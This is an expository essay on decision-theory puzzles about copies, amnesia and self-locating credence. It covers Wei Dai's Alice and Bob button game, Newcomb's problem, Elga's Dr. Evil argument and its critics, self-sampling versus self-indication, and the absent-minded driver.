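# Decision puzzles about copies and erased memories: should you act on the probability of being each person?

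## The Alice and Bob puzzle and the ideas it uses

Decision theory studies how a person should choose when she does not know what will follow from each of her options. In most of its problems, she is unsure of some fact about the world, such as whether it will rain, how a coin landed, or what a rival will bid. In a smaller group of puzzles, several people, or several copies of one person, lose the memories that would tell them apart, and each must then make the same choice without knowing which of them she is. The choice rewards one of them and punishes another.

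The standard advice to someone in doubt is to weigh each outcome by its probability. A person who has forgotten whether she is Alice or Bob can try to follow it. She weighs what Alice would get by the probability that she is Alice, and what Bob would get by the probability that she is Bob. But her case differs from an ordinary gamble, where nobody receives the winnings the gambler misses, because Alice and Bob both exist and each will collect winnings or pay losses at the end.

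Wei Dai, a cryptographer, described the difficulty in a few lines on 28 February 2001, in a message to the everything-list, a mailing list he had launched three years earlier for discussing theories that all possible universes exist. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists the message under the title "another anthropic reasoning paradox". Anthropic reasoning, as Dai meant it, is reasoning about which observer one is likely to be, given all the observers there are.

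### One round

An experimenter gives two volunteers, Alice and Bob, temporary amnesia. They do not know each other. She puts them in identical virtual environments and gives both the same instructions. Pressing button 1 costs the presser $9. Pressing button 2 wins $10 for the presser if the presser is Alice, and costs the presser $10 if the presser is Bob. (Dai's message mentions three buttons but gives effects for only two, and the puzzle needs no third.)

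To work out what each should do, take the rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* starts from. A utility is a number for how much the chooser wants an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results; then choose the option with the highest total. Suppose for now that a dollar is worth one unit of utility and that both people care only about their own money. Write q for the presser's credence, or degree of belief, that the presser is Bob. Then:

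- button 1 has an expected utility of −9, whoever the presser is;
- button 2 has an expected utility of (1 − q) × 10 + q × (−10), which is 10 − 20q.

With no evidence either way, each person sets q at one half. Button 2 is then worth 0 and button 1 is worth −9, so both people press button 2. Dai assumed that everyone would agree up to this point.

He then supposed that the experimenter runs Bob's mind on different hardware, which gives it a much higher measure than Alice's. Measure is a weight for how much a mind exists, and running more copies is one simple way to raise it. *The Anthropic Trilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains measure as "amount of experience" and points out that you have no way of knowing how many processors you run on. So Alice and Bob can't learn their measure from anything in their rooms, but they can reason from the set-up if the experimenter describes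 it to them. Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the same list, had suggested two weeks before the puzzle that the measure of one kind of thought, divided by the total measure, works roughly like a probability in decisions. On that rule, if Bob's mind has 99 times the measure of Alice's, both people should set q at 0.99. Button 2 is then worth 10 − 19.8, or −9.8, so both press button 1.

The presser switches to button 1 when q passes 0.95, which on Mallah's rule means that Bob has more than 19 times Alice's measure. Compared with button 1, button 2 makes Alice $19 better off and Bob $1 worse off, so a presser who thinks they are more than 19 times as likely to be Bob as Alice will give up the chance of the $19 to save the $1.

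The change of hardware doesn't affect the payoffs. Bob loses $10 only once if he presses button 2, however many machines are running him. If both people press button 2, their winnings and losses cancel, and if both press button 1, they lose a total of $18.

This is not yet much of a paradox, though, because Bob is a dollar better off when both press button 1, and a defender of anthropic reasoning can answer that Bob has most of the measure. Mallah (2001), in *Re: another anthropic reasoning*, the reply he sent the next day, thought that even an outside observer who cared equally about the two people would want more presses of button 1 in the single round. Adding Alice's dollars to Bob's one for one requires a judgement about how much each person counts, which someone can refuse to make.

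### Two rounds with the roles swapped

Dai's second version needs no such judgement. After the first round, the experimenter runs another with the roles reversed. Button 2 now wins $10 for Bob and costs Alice $10, and Alice's mind has the greater measure. The amnesia lasts through both rounds. In round two, each person again reasons that they are very probably the one who would lose money from button 2, so each presses button 1.

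| What both people press, both times | Alice, round 1 | Bob, round 1 | Alice, round 2 | Bob, round 2 | Each person's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button 1 | −$9 | −$9 | −$9 | −$9 | −$18 |
| Button 2 | +$10 | −$10 | −$10 | +$10 | $0 |

Alice and Bob each end up losing $18. If they had pressed button 2 both times, each would have broken even. Both would prefer that result, so we can call it better without weighing one person's welfare against the other's.

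In round one Alice is 99% sure that she is Bob. Acting on this mistaken belief costs her $19, the difference between winning $10 and losing $9. In round two she is 99% sure that she is Alice, which is correct, and acting on that belief saves her $1. Bob has the same two experiences in the opposite order. So each of them is right once and wrong once, whatever the measures, and being wrong costs 19 times as much as being right saves. In each round the confident belief is true of exactly one of the two people who get paid, so the frequency of true beliefs among them is 50% rather than the 99% that each of them assigns.

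The credence is also unusual because it is self-locating, which means that it concerns who, where or when you are in a world. An ordinary credence concerns which world is actual. Here each person may know everything about the world that matters, including that there is one Alice and one Bob, what each button does to each of them, and whose mind has the greater measure, and still not know which of the two they are. Perry (2007), in *"Borges and I" and "I"*, retells a story by the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda about a war hero with amnesia. Such a man could read every report of the hero's deeds without learning that they were his own.

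### Instances and policies

An instance is one occasion on which a given mind, with given memories, makes the choice. It may be a copy, an awakening or a simulation. Dai had written of "instances of you" thirteen days before he posed the puzzle. In *no need for anthropic reasoning*, Dai (2001) explained the idea with an oracle, a machine without feelings that someone has built to serve a goal by answering questions. Before it answers, the oracle finds every instance of itself that is about to answer the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen if all those instances gave it, and gives the answer with the best result.

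Dai proposed that people do the same. Suppose you must bet on a coin that has already landed. In a large enough universe, it fell heads in some places and tails in others, with an instance of you in each, and none of them can tell which one she is. On Dai's proposal, you decide by asking what would follow if all of these instances bet the same way, and you don't need to ask how probable it is that your coin fell heads.

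Alice and Bob stretch the word a little, because they began as strangers and only the loss of their memories has put them in the same position. Still, the same procedure is easy to run on their case. It amounts to choosing a policy, a rule that fixes what to do in each state of information and so binds every instance that is in that state. With one round, and leaving aside policies that toss a coin, there are only two: "press 1" and "press 2". The best outcome for the pair would be for Alice to press button 2 and Bob button 1, which would leave her with $10, cost him $9 and put the two of them a dollar ahead. No policy can bring that about, because "press 2 if you are Alice" is of no use to someone who does not know whether she is. (Updateless decision theory, or UDT, which Dai later developed, ranks whole policies in this way by the chooser's prior probabilities.)

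Choosing by policy clearly favors "press 2" in the two-round game, because it is better for each person. In the single round, it doesn't determine a choice without a way to weigh Alice's $19 against Bob's $1. Dai's oracle doesn't have to decide whose money counts, because it has a goal from the start.

### Newcomb's problem

In decision theory, the idea that you might choose for everyone in your position goes back to a puzzle without amnesia. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A being who is extremely good at predicting people offers you two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both. If the being predicted that you would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. If it predicted that you would take both, it left the opaque box empty. In Eliezer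 Yudkowsky's version, from *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), you have watched a thousand such games and the prediction was right every time. The being has already moved on, and the contents can no longer change.

| | The being predicted one box | The being predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Both main answers use expected utility. They differ over which probabilities belong in it.

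Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Its defenders calculate an act's expected value using the probability of each prediction given that act. Suppose the being is right 99% of the time. Then taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. With these payoffs, taking one box is worth more whenever the being's accuracy is above 50.05%.

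Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Your choice cannot change the prediction, so a causal decision theorist uses the same probability of a full box for both acts. If that probability is p, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so she takes both. When someone points out that the people who take one box end up rich, she answers that the being has chosen to reward irrationality.

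There are cases where the causal answer looks plainly right. In one that Yudkowsky uses, people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who do not, but only because a certain gene produces both the abscesses and the taste for gum. Among those with the gene, 89% of chewers die and 99% of non-chewers; among those without it, 8% and 11%. Chewing protects everybody, and yet it would be bad news to hear that you had started. Someone who refused the gum to avoid the bad news would only be raising her own risk. (Some defenders of EDT reply that a chooser who already notices her own craving learns nothing more from the act of chewing.)

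The dispute is still open. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers took both boxes and 31.2% took one. Horwich argued in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute.

### One choice, several outcomes

A variant with two people provides the link to Alice and Bob. In *Prisoners Dilemma* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis imagined two prisoners in separate rooms, each with a transparent box holding $1,000 that he may take. If a prisoner leaves the money, he gets nothing for doing so, but his partner receives $1,000,000. Each prisoner's payoffs are those in the table above, with his partner's choice in place of the prediction. If the two think alike and know it, a prisoner's decision to leave the $1,000 is excellent evidence that he will receive $1,000,000,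 but it doesn't cause him to receive it.

In Dai's puzzle, the two choosers are again in separate rooms with the same information and instructions. Alice does not cause Bob to press button 2 by pressing it herself. But if they both follow the same reasoning, she is unlikely to press it unless he does too.

Whether this matters depends on what the presser cares about. With q at 0.99 and a single round, CDT and EDT give the same answer to someone who wants only her own money, because the other person's button has no effect on her winnings. Both theories value button 2 at 10 − 20q, which is −9.8, and button 1 at −9, so she presses button 1. The puzzle is therefore not just a version of Newcomb's problem, and adopting EDT does not solve it. If she instead cares equally about every dollar that either person wins or loses, the two theories disagree. Under CDT she counts only what her own press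 adds, which is still −9.8 for button 2 and −9 for button 1, so she presses button 1. Under EDT she reasons that both of them will press whatever she presses, so she compares a joint total of $0 for button 2 with −$18 for button 1 and presses button 2. These totals do not depend on her credence about who she is.

In the two-round game, evidential reasoning can lead even a selfish chooser to press button 2, provided she knows that the mirrored round is coming and expects to reason the same way in both rounds. Pressing 2 now is then evidence that she will press 2 later, and pressing 2 both times leaves her with $0 instead of −$18, whichever person she is.

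Yudkowsky distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the gum case by asking whether you would bind yourself in advance if you could. Before the being makes its prediction, even a causal decision theorist would commit to taking one box, because her commitment would cause the million to be there. She has no such reason to swear off gum. On the morning of the experiment, while they still know their names, Alice and Bob would both commit to pressing button 2 throughout the two-round game. For the single round, Alice would commit but Bob would not, because he stands to lose a dollar by it. The two-round puzzle therefore resembles Newcomb's problem in this respect, while the single round is partly a conflict of interest. Mallah compared the selfish version to a prisoner's dilemma, and Dai (2002) came to think that he had made a mistake about a similar puzzle involving copies by forgetting to apply game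 theory.

The puzzle still differs from Newcomb's problem in that Alice and Bob both exist, whereas the opaque box is either full or empty and nobody lives through the other possibility. Hal Finney, another contributor to the everything-list, argued in the thread *relevance of the real measure* (2001) that the consequences you experience will follow measure, so you cannot choose whatever measure you like. In a later thread, *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), he was less sure that the belief must govern the choice. He wrote that if there are 91 people in one case and one in the other, it seems compelling to think that you are in the larger group, but he asked whether you might still want to ignore that probability when you choose. Dai's puzzle raises the same doubt about whether "I am probably Bob" is a reason for action when Alice is equally real.

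## What it means to say "I am probably Bob"

In Dai's puzzle, the credence in being Bob is one half when Alice and Bob run on the same hardware, and 0.99 when Bob's mind has 99 times the measure of Alice's. Few people would object to the one half, but it is not obvious what supports it. A fair coin's shape and the way it spins justify a credence of one half in heads, whereas nothing like a toss put the presser into Alice's room or Bob's. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga tried to show that an even split is nevertheless required.

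### Elga's argument for equal credence

Elga begins with a case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. A man named O'Leary is locked in the trunk of his car overnight. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes at 1:00, he ought to be unsure of the time. He remembers no earlier awakening, but he knows that the same would be true at 2:00, so this is no evidence either way.

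Elga uses centered worlds to work out how unsure O'Leary should be. A centered world is a possible world with one person and one time marked in it as "me" and "now". Elga calls two centered worlds similar when they belong to the same possible world and the marked people could not tell from the inside which of the two situations they were in. His principle, Indifference, is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". O'Leary should therefore give each time a credence of one half.

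Without the restriction to a single possible world, you would have to think you were just as likely to be a brain in a vat with fake experiences as to be living an ordinary life, since the two would feel the same. Elga rejects the unrestricted claim as absurd.

The argument for Indifference concerns a man named Al. Researchers copy him in his sleep, and the next morning Al and the duplicate wake up in states that neither could tell apart. To show that Al should divide his credence evenly, Elga adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it while Al sleeps and make the duplicate however it lands. Elga then makes three claims about Al's credence in heads:

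1. When Al wakes up, it should be 10%, because he knew the chance beforehand and has learned nothing about the toss.
2. If he then found out that he was Al, it should stay at 10%, because the copying went the same way on heads as on tails.
3. If he instead found out that "either the coin landed heads and I am Al, or it landed tails and I am the duplicate", it should still stay at 10%.

The even split follows by arithmetic. By claim 2, "tails and I am Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al", and by claim 3, so is "tails and I am the duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since tails has a probability of 90%, each gets 45%. "Heads and I am Al" gets a ninth of that, or 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and I am the duplicate". Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 45% plus 5%, or 50%.

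Claim 3 is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a variant in which only Al wakes up if the coin landed heads, and only the duplicate wakes up if it landed tails. Whoever wakes up has exactly the information that claim 3 describes. Elga argues that this person has learned nothing about the coin, because somebody was going to wake up in this state of mind however it landed. Al can't use his memories of being Al to conclude that the coin landed heads, because the duplicate would have the same memories.

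Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, objected that this reasoning is circular. Suppose that Al starts with some credence a that he is Al. By Bayes' theorem, the information in claim 3 moves his credence in heads from 0.1 to

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)).

If a is 0.9, the result is 0.5, as it should be, since someone who is nearly sure that he is Al should take his waking up as good evidence of heads. The result is 0.1 only when a is one half, so Al may keep his credence in heads at 10% only if he already divides his credence evenly between being Al and being the duplicate. That even split is what Elga set out to prove. The algebra is correct, but it shows that the judgement about the coin is right only if the even split is, and vice versa. Someone who finds the judgement about the coin obvious can still use it to support the even split, but it will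 not persuade anyone who doubts the split. Azhar and colleagues think that an even split is a reasonable default when nothing favors either possibility. They deny only that logic requires it.

Elga extends the argument from one duplicate to many by comparing the possibilities two at a time. For any two people who share your state of mind, the coin argument implies that if you suppose you are one of them, you should give equal credence to being each. Since this holds for every pair, all of the possibilities get the same credence. With a hundred indistinguishable people in the world, you should give 1% credence to being each of them.

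### Dr. Evil's surrender

Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a letter telling him that it has made a duplicate of him, Dup, who lives on Earth in a replica of the base and is now reading the same letter. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies.

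By Indifference, Dr. Evil should now think it as likely as not that he is Dup. Elga concludes that he ought to surrender, because his plans are not worth the risk of torture. The choice has the same structure as the one that Alice and Bob face:

| | Alice, or Dr. Evil | Bob, or Dup |
|---|---|---|
| Press 2, or hold out | wins $10, or carries out his plan | loses $10, or suffers torture |
| Press 1, or surrender | loses $9, or gives up his plan | loses $9, or receives good treatment |

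In both cases, two people with the same information will do the same thing, but one does better if they both take the risk and the other does better if they both play safe. If the two villains surrender, the real Dr. Evil gives up his plan because he fears torture, although he was never going to be tortured.

Elga distinguishes what Dr. Evil ought to believe from how his beliefs and values ought to guide his action. The coin argument deals only with belief. Elga gets from an even credence to surrender by weighing the outcomes in the usual way, and he gives no separate argument for doing so. Dai's two-round game gives a reason to doubt this step. Before the letter came, a Dr. Evil who cared nothing for duplicates would have bound himself to ignore it, just as Alice, while she still knew her name, would have bound herself to press button 2.

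Elga is not entirely comfortable with his conclusion either. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state of mind as his, and arranging torture for any that surrendered. When he read the letter, he would be confident that he was one of those brains and would refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. This is the same trick as moving Bob to bigger hardware. Each side changes what it is rational for the letter's reader to do by adding minds to the world, without changing the real Dr. Evil's prospects.

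The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks this is reason enough to reject the principle. He points out in *Indifference* that a skeptic with enough skill and money could win any argument by building brains in vats that match his opponent's. Elga accepts something close to this. He retells Hartry Field's story about a maintenance man who is dusting brains in vats when he notices that the program feeding them is labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". Elga agrees that this man should start to wonder whether he is such a brain, and that if there are very many of them he should be confident that he is.

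### Weatherson's objection

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, raises a different objection, that Elga mistakes uncertainty for risk. A roulette player does not know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Nobody has comparable grounds for a precise probability that there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson follows the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes in calling the first kind of proposition risky and the second uncertain. He thinks that "I am Dup" is uncertain, because not knowing which person you are does not by itself give you a reason to assign a probability of exactly 50%.

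He proposes that a person's credence may be a range instead of a number. If you know you are either Dr. Evil or Dup, you might give each possibility the range from 0.2 to 0.8, or even from 0 to 1. This treats the two alike, as symmetry seems to require, without claiming that the odds are even.

Weatherson also uses the range to answer the coin argument. Mack bets on a race with six horses by rolling a fair die and backing the horse with that number. Jane knows his method but nothing about horses. At first she can give a probability of 1/6 to the die having landed on 2. Then she hears that Mack has won, so the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Her credence about the die is now as vague as her credence about the horse. In the same way, Al's credence in heads was 10% when he went to sleep, but if only one person wakes up, the coin landed heads if and only if that person is Al. Weatherson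 grants that Al has no reason to raise or lower his credence, but denies that this is a reason to leave it at 10%.

He adds a case in which Dr. Evil has made infinitely many duplicates of a woman named Morgan and numbered them. If Morgan gives every number the same credence, that credence must be zero, so her credences add up to zero even though she is certain to have some number. This violates countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable set of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities.

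A defender of equal credence can answer some of these objections. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, thought it perfectly reasonable to spread credence evenly over the whole numbers, and gave up countable additivity for that reason. Weatherson replies that giving it up has serious drawbacks. Schwarz says he is not convinced that the charge about risk and uncertainty is true, though he doesn't explain why. Anyone who has to act can also use the default that Azhar and colleagues recommend. Keynes, in a passage that Weatherson quotes, conceded that the need to act compels us to behave as if we had calculated the probabilities.

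For Alice and Bob, the dispute often makes no difference. If the presser's probability of being Bob ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, button 2 is worth between +6 and −6, which is always better than button 1's −9. The choice becomes unclear only if the range extends above 0.95. If it runs from 0 to 1, button 2 is worth anywhere from +10 to −10, and her credence doesn't help her choose. Weatherson would accept that result, since he thinks this sort of ignorance offers little guidance to action.

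### When the number of people is also in doubt

Elga's principle covers people who all exist in one world. It does not cover cases where you are also unsure how many such people there are. Philosophers have two main rules for these, both named by Nick Bostrom. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the group of observers you count as relevantly like yourself. Under the self-indication assumption, as the LessWrong wiki page *Self-Indication Assumption* defines it, you reason as if someone had picked you at random from all possible observers, each weighted by the probability that he or she exists. (Bostrom first used the second name for an extra premise that yields this rule when combined with self-sampling.)

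Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin. She creates one person if it lands heads, or two people in identical rooms if it lands tails. You wake up in such a room and know the set-up.

| | Heads | Tails, first person | Tails, second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Self-indication | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Self-sampling leaves the coin's odds unchanged, so the person on heads gets one half and the two people on tails get a quarter each. Self-indication gives each of the three possible people one third, because each exists with probability one half. Both rules give the two people on tails equal credence, as Elga's principle requires, but that principle alone does not lead to equal thirds. As *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) points out, being unable to tell the three situations apart doesn't make them equally likely, and the answer changes if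 the coin is unfair. With a 10% chance of heads, self-indication gives heads 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9), or about 5%, while self-sampling leaves it at 10%.

Each rule has an uncomfortable consequence. Suppose you learn that you are the first person. Under self-sampling, your credence in heads rises to 2/3, because you had given 1/2 to heads and only 1/4 to being the first person on tails. If the experimenter created the first person before tossing the coin, you would then seem able to predict a fair toss that has not yet happened. A forum post, *Does the Self-Sampling Assumption Imply Clairvoyance?*, draws this conclusion for a version in which one person wakes on one day or two, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Under self-indication, your credence in heads after learning that you are first is a sensible 1/2. But if the experimenter had promised to create a million people on tails, you would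 wake up almost certain of tails before learning anything more.

Alice and Bob both know that there is one Alice and one Bob, so if each counts once, both rules give a probability of one half. To reach 0.99, Dai's presser needs a further premise about what the extra hardware does.

### Do 99 machines make Bob more likely?

Suppose Bob has greater measure because 99 machines run his mind in step, while one machine runs Alice. If the 99 machines hold 99 people, each with a separate stream of experience, Elga's principle assigns a probability of 1% to being each of the hundred people, and a presser should be 99% confident that she is one of the Bobs. If the machines hold a single Bob who is run redundantly, the principle assigns a probability of 50% to being him. Elga defined a centered world by a person and a time, but this does not settle how many people 99 synchronized machines contain.

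In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explored what follows if more copies carry more weight, and what follows if they don't. If they do, you could buy a ticket in a lottery with odds of a billion to one against you and arrange for a computer to make a trillion copies of you if you win. The computer would run the copies for ten seconds and then merge them. During those seconds the winning copies would outweigh the losing possibility by about a thousand to one, so you could be nearly certain of seeing "You won!", even though the draw itself would be no different. If more copies don't carry more weight, it becomes harder to dismiss the idea that you are a Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms by chance out of random matter and vanishes a moment later. A large enough universe contains at least one copy of every possible mind, including these, and you could no longer dismiss the idea by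 saying that they are outnumbered.

Some writers assign weights by something other than the number of minds. *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation* (2017) considers a Dr. Evil with two copies on Earth. If there are three people, he should give a credence of 2/3 to being on Earth. The paper argues that the answer is still 2/3 if there is only one mind with three bodies, which will split when the door opens and the bodies see different things, because two of the three bodies are on Earth. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement splits the world into branches with an observer in each. In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Sebens and Carroll (2014) defend equal credence for ordinary duplicates like Dup, but for branches they use the Born rule, the standard quantum formula for probabilities, which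 can give two observers very unequal credences. So "measure" may mean a count of copies or a physical quantity, and no one has shown that, in either sense, a computer's size determines how much credence to give to being the mind it runs.

### Dai's ten-sided die

Dai came to think that the credence didn't matter. In the 2007 thread *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, he argued against the view that you should treat your present experience as a random draw from all experiences, weighted by measure. In his example, a mad scientist has destroyed your brain by scanning it, and you now live in a simulation that you can never leave. The scientist throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 copies of you. He then asks you whether it landed on 0, and if you are right, he will support your spouse and children. The copies are identical and deterministic, so they all give the same answer.

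There is one possible world for each of the die's ten faces. The world with 0 contains 91 instances of you and the other nine contain one each, making 100 in total. Weighting by measure therefore gives 0 a credence of 0.91, as self-indication also would. Dai would still answer "not 0", because that answer supports his family in nine worlds out of ten, and the number of copies has no effect on what he cares about.

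Finney agreed about the answer but not about what it proved. He argued that if the copies lived apart for days and became plainly different people, the credence would seem correct, and people would still ignore it for the sake of the family. So the fact that people ignore it in Dai's case cannot show that it is mistaken. Dai replied that if we end up ignoring the credence, there is no point in computing it, and we can instead think directly about the measure of each outcome.

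Finney is right that the bet does not refute the belief. Someone with a credence of 0.91 can even reach Dai's answer by noticing that 91 instances share a single payment. If each instance counts only its own share, answering "0" is worth 0.91 × 1/91, or 0.01 of a payment, and answering "not 0" is worth 0.09, which restores the odds of nine to one in favor of "not 0". But this also supports Dai's complaint, because dividing by 91 only cancels the effect of having counted the copies in the credence.

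The same correction changes the answer for Alice and Bob, because Bob loses his $10 only once. If we assign each of his 99 machines only 1/99 of that loss, button 2 is worth 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 10/99 = 0. Button 1 is worth −0.18, so someone who is 99% sure of being Bob presses button 2.

A selfish presser may reject the correction. Stathis Papaioannou, another member of the list, noted that Dai's scientist copies you but not your family, and that the problem would change if he copied them too or if you wanted a reward for yourself. If 99 machines run Bob's mind and his loss hurts once on each, the full 0.99 belongs in the calculation. That depends on whether each copy's welfare counts separately, which we can't settle with a theory of belief.

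### Credence as a way of caring

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) goes further than Dai and denies that there is a correct credence to ignore. She distinguishes two kinds of doubt about where you are. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has an ordinary question, because her body woke her at a particular time and an observer could investigate when. Dr. Evil's doubt is what Adlam calls pure. An observer who knows all about the base and the replica has nothing left to find out. No process placed "me" in one of them rather than the other, so no such process could make one credence more accurate than another.

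Her main argument is about betting. Suppose someone makes five copies of you, assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random, and feeds each in proportion to its number while it lies in a coma for a year. The copies wake up with very different body masses but can't yet notice the difference. Each must bet on its own number, and since they think alike, they all make the same bet. If you want as many copies as possible to win, they should all bet on 1, as if each copy were equally likely to be you. If you care about copies in proportion to their mass, they should all bet on 10. Both policies succeed by their own standard, and no experiment could show that one rests on the better credence.

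In general, if a chooser gives weight cᵢ to the winnings of person i, she should bet as though her credence in being that person were cᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. The credence restates how much she cares about each person. Adlam calls this a "caring measure", a term borrowed from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who used it for the branches of quantum mechanics. In roulette, by contrast, once you have decided to win as much money as possible over many spins, you still have to study the wheel to learn which credences will achieve that.

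Someone could accept this about betting and still hold that an even split is the only reasonable belief. The philosopher David Builes argues that there is never a reason to favor one of two indistinguishable positions, and that anyone who did would strangely disagree with a twin who has the same evidence. Adlam answers that if no reason could ever bear on the question, nothing requires an even split or any other distribution. You could just as well divide the possibilities equally by mass as by person. The twins' disagreement is a fault only if there is a right answer for them to agree on.

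This reply works best for perfect duplicates, which Alice and Bob may not be. Adlam describes two copies of a woman, one with blue hair and one with green, neither of whom has seen a mirror. Each copy's doubt about which one she is remains pure until one of the dyes makes its wearer's eyes sting. The copy with sore eyes can then ask which dye stings, which is an ordinary question about the world. Alice and Bob began as different people, and amnesia might leave a presser with a habit that only one of them has, such as humming. That habit would be evidence about who she is, and a record of many such experiments could show how often pressers who hum turn out to be Bob. Extra hardware would not change that record if it were tallied by person. The experimenter would have to erase every such difference to create pure doubt.

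If she does, then on Adlam's view a presser who adopts the 0.99 probability of being Bob is choosing to care 99 times as much about Bob's money as about Alice's. She is just as free to weigh the two evenly, and in the two-round game the hardware gives her no reason to shift her concern from Bob to Alice between rounds.

It is hard to feel this way about your own future. Yudkowsky wrote that he could not give up asking what he would see happen next. In a comment on his essay, Dai said he had spent quite a bit of time trying to make such probabilities work before deciding that they had no place in a decision theory for agents who can copy and merge themselves. He admitted that this left a problem, because many of our preferences are about what we expect to experience. Suppose you are going to be tortured in an hour, and before then you can make as many copies of yourself as you like, none of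 whom will be tortured. Dai thought you would need some way of deciding whether to make them before you could give up the probabilities.

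## One person who forgets: the absent-minded driver and Sleeping Beauty's bets

Alice and Bob each have their own money, so a choice can be good for one and bad for the other. The question of credence is easier to study when every instance belongs to one person, with a single pool of money. The best policy is then the one that leaves her richest on average, and we can ask which credences and which decision theory would lead her to follow it. Game theorists study such cases as games of imperfect recall, in which a player forgets earlier moves or information.

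### The driver's plan

The best-known case comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his late-night drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another.

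If he has to settle on a single act, he cannot get home, because he will do the same thing at both junctions. Always exiting is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1, so he plans to drive on. This plan takes him through both junctions, so when he reaches one, he gives a credence of one half to each. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4, or 2, which is twice what his plan offers. He now wants to change his plan, although his preferences are the same and he has learned nothing, since he always knew that he would reach a junction. But if he is the sort of driver who exits, he would have exited at the first junction, so this must be the first junction, where exiting leads to the worst outcome.

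He does better with a random device. Suppose he drives on with probability p at each junction, drawing afresh each time. From the bar, this policy is worth

0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

A fair coin gives him 1.25, which is better than the motel. The slope of the expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, so the best plan uses that value and is worth 4/3. Randomizing helps only because he can meet the same situation twice on one journey, which Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness. Without absentmindedness, some fixed plan always does at least as well as any random one.

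The random device does not remove the conflict, though. On the best plan, he reaches the second junction on two drives out of three, so over many drives three of every five junctions he meets are first ones. If he goes by this frequency, his credence in being at the first junction is 3/5. Suppose he now looks for the best p to use from here on. At the second junction p is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, so if a is his credence in being at the first junction, he maximizes

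a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p).

The maximum is at p = (7a − 3)/(6a), which is 1/3 when a is 3/5. By this calculation, switching to 1/3 is worth 1.8 and keeping to 2/3 is worth 1.6. But a driver who reasons this way will do so at the first junction too, so he will use 1/3 for the whole drive. Calculated at the bar, that policy is worth 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, the same as a guaranteed night in the motel.

### Varying only the present choice

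The naive driver assumes that his choice will determine what he does at this junction and any later one, but he treats whatever he did at an earlier one as fixed. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) denied that there was a paradox. They argued that a driver at one junction can determine only what he does there. He should take his behavior at the other junction as given, whether that junction is ahead of him or behind him, while recognizing that the same reasoning applies at both.

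Let q be the probability that he drives on at the other junction. The calculation goes as follows:

1. His credence in being at the first junction is 1/(1 + q), and in being at the second it is q/(1 + q).
2. Exiting now pays 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, so it is worth 4q/(1 + q).
3. Driving on now leads from the first junction to the second, where he can expect 4 − 3q, and from the second to the motel, which pays 1. It is worth (4 − 3q + q)/(1 + q), or (4 − 2q)/(1 + q).
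4. Driving on is therefore better than exiting by (4 − 6q)/(1 + q).

He would rather drive on for certain if q is below 2/3 and exit if it is above 2/3. At 2/3 both acts are worth 8/5, so he has no reason to change the plan he made in the bar. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* gives a short version of this derivation.

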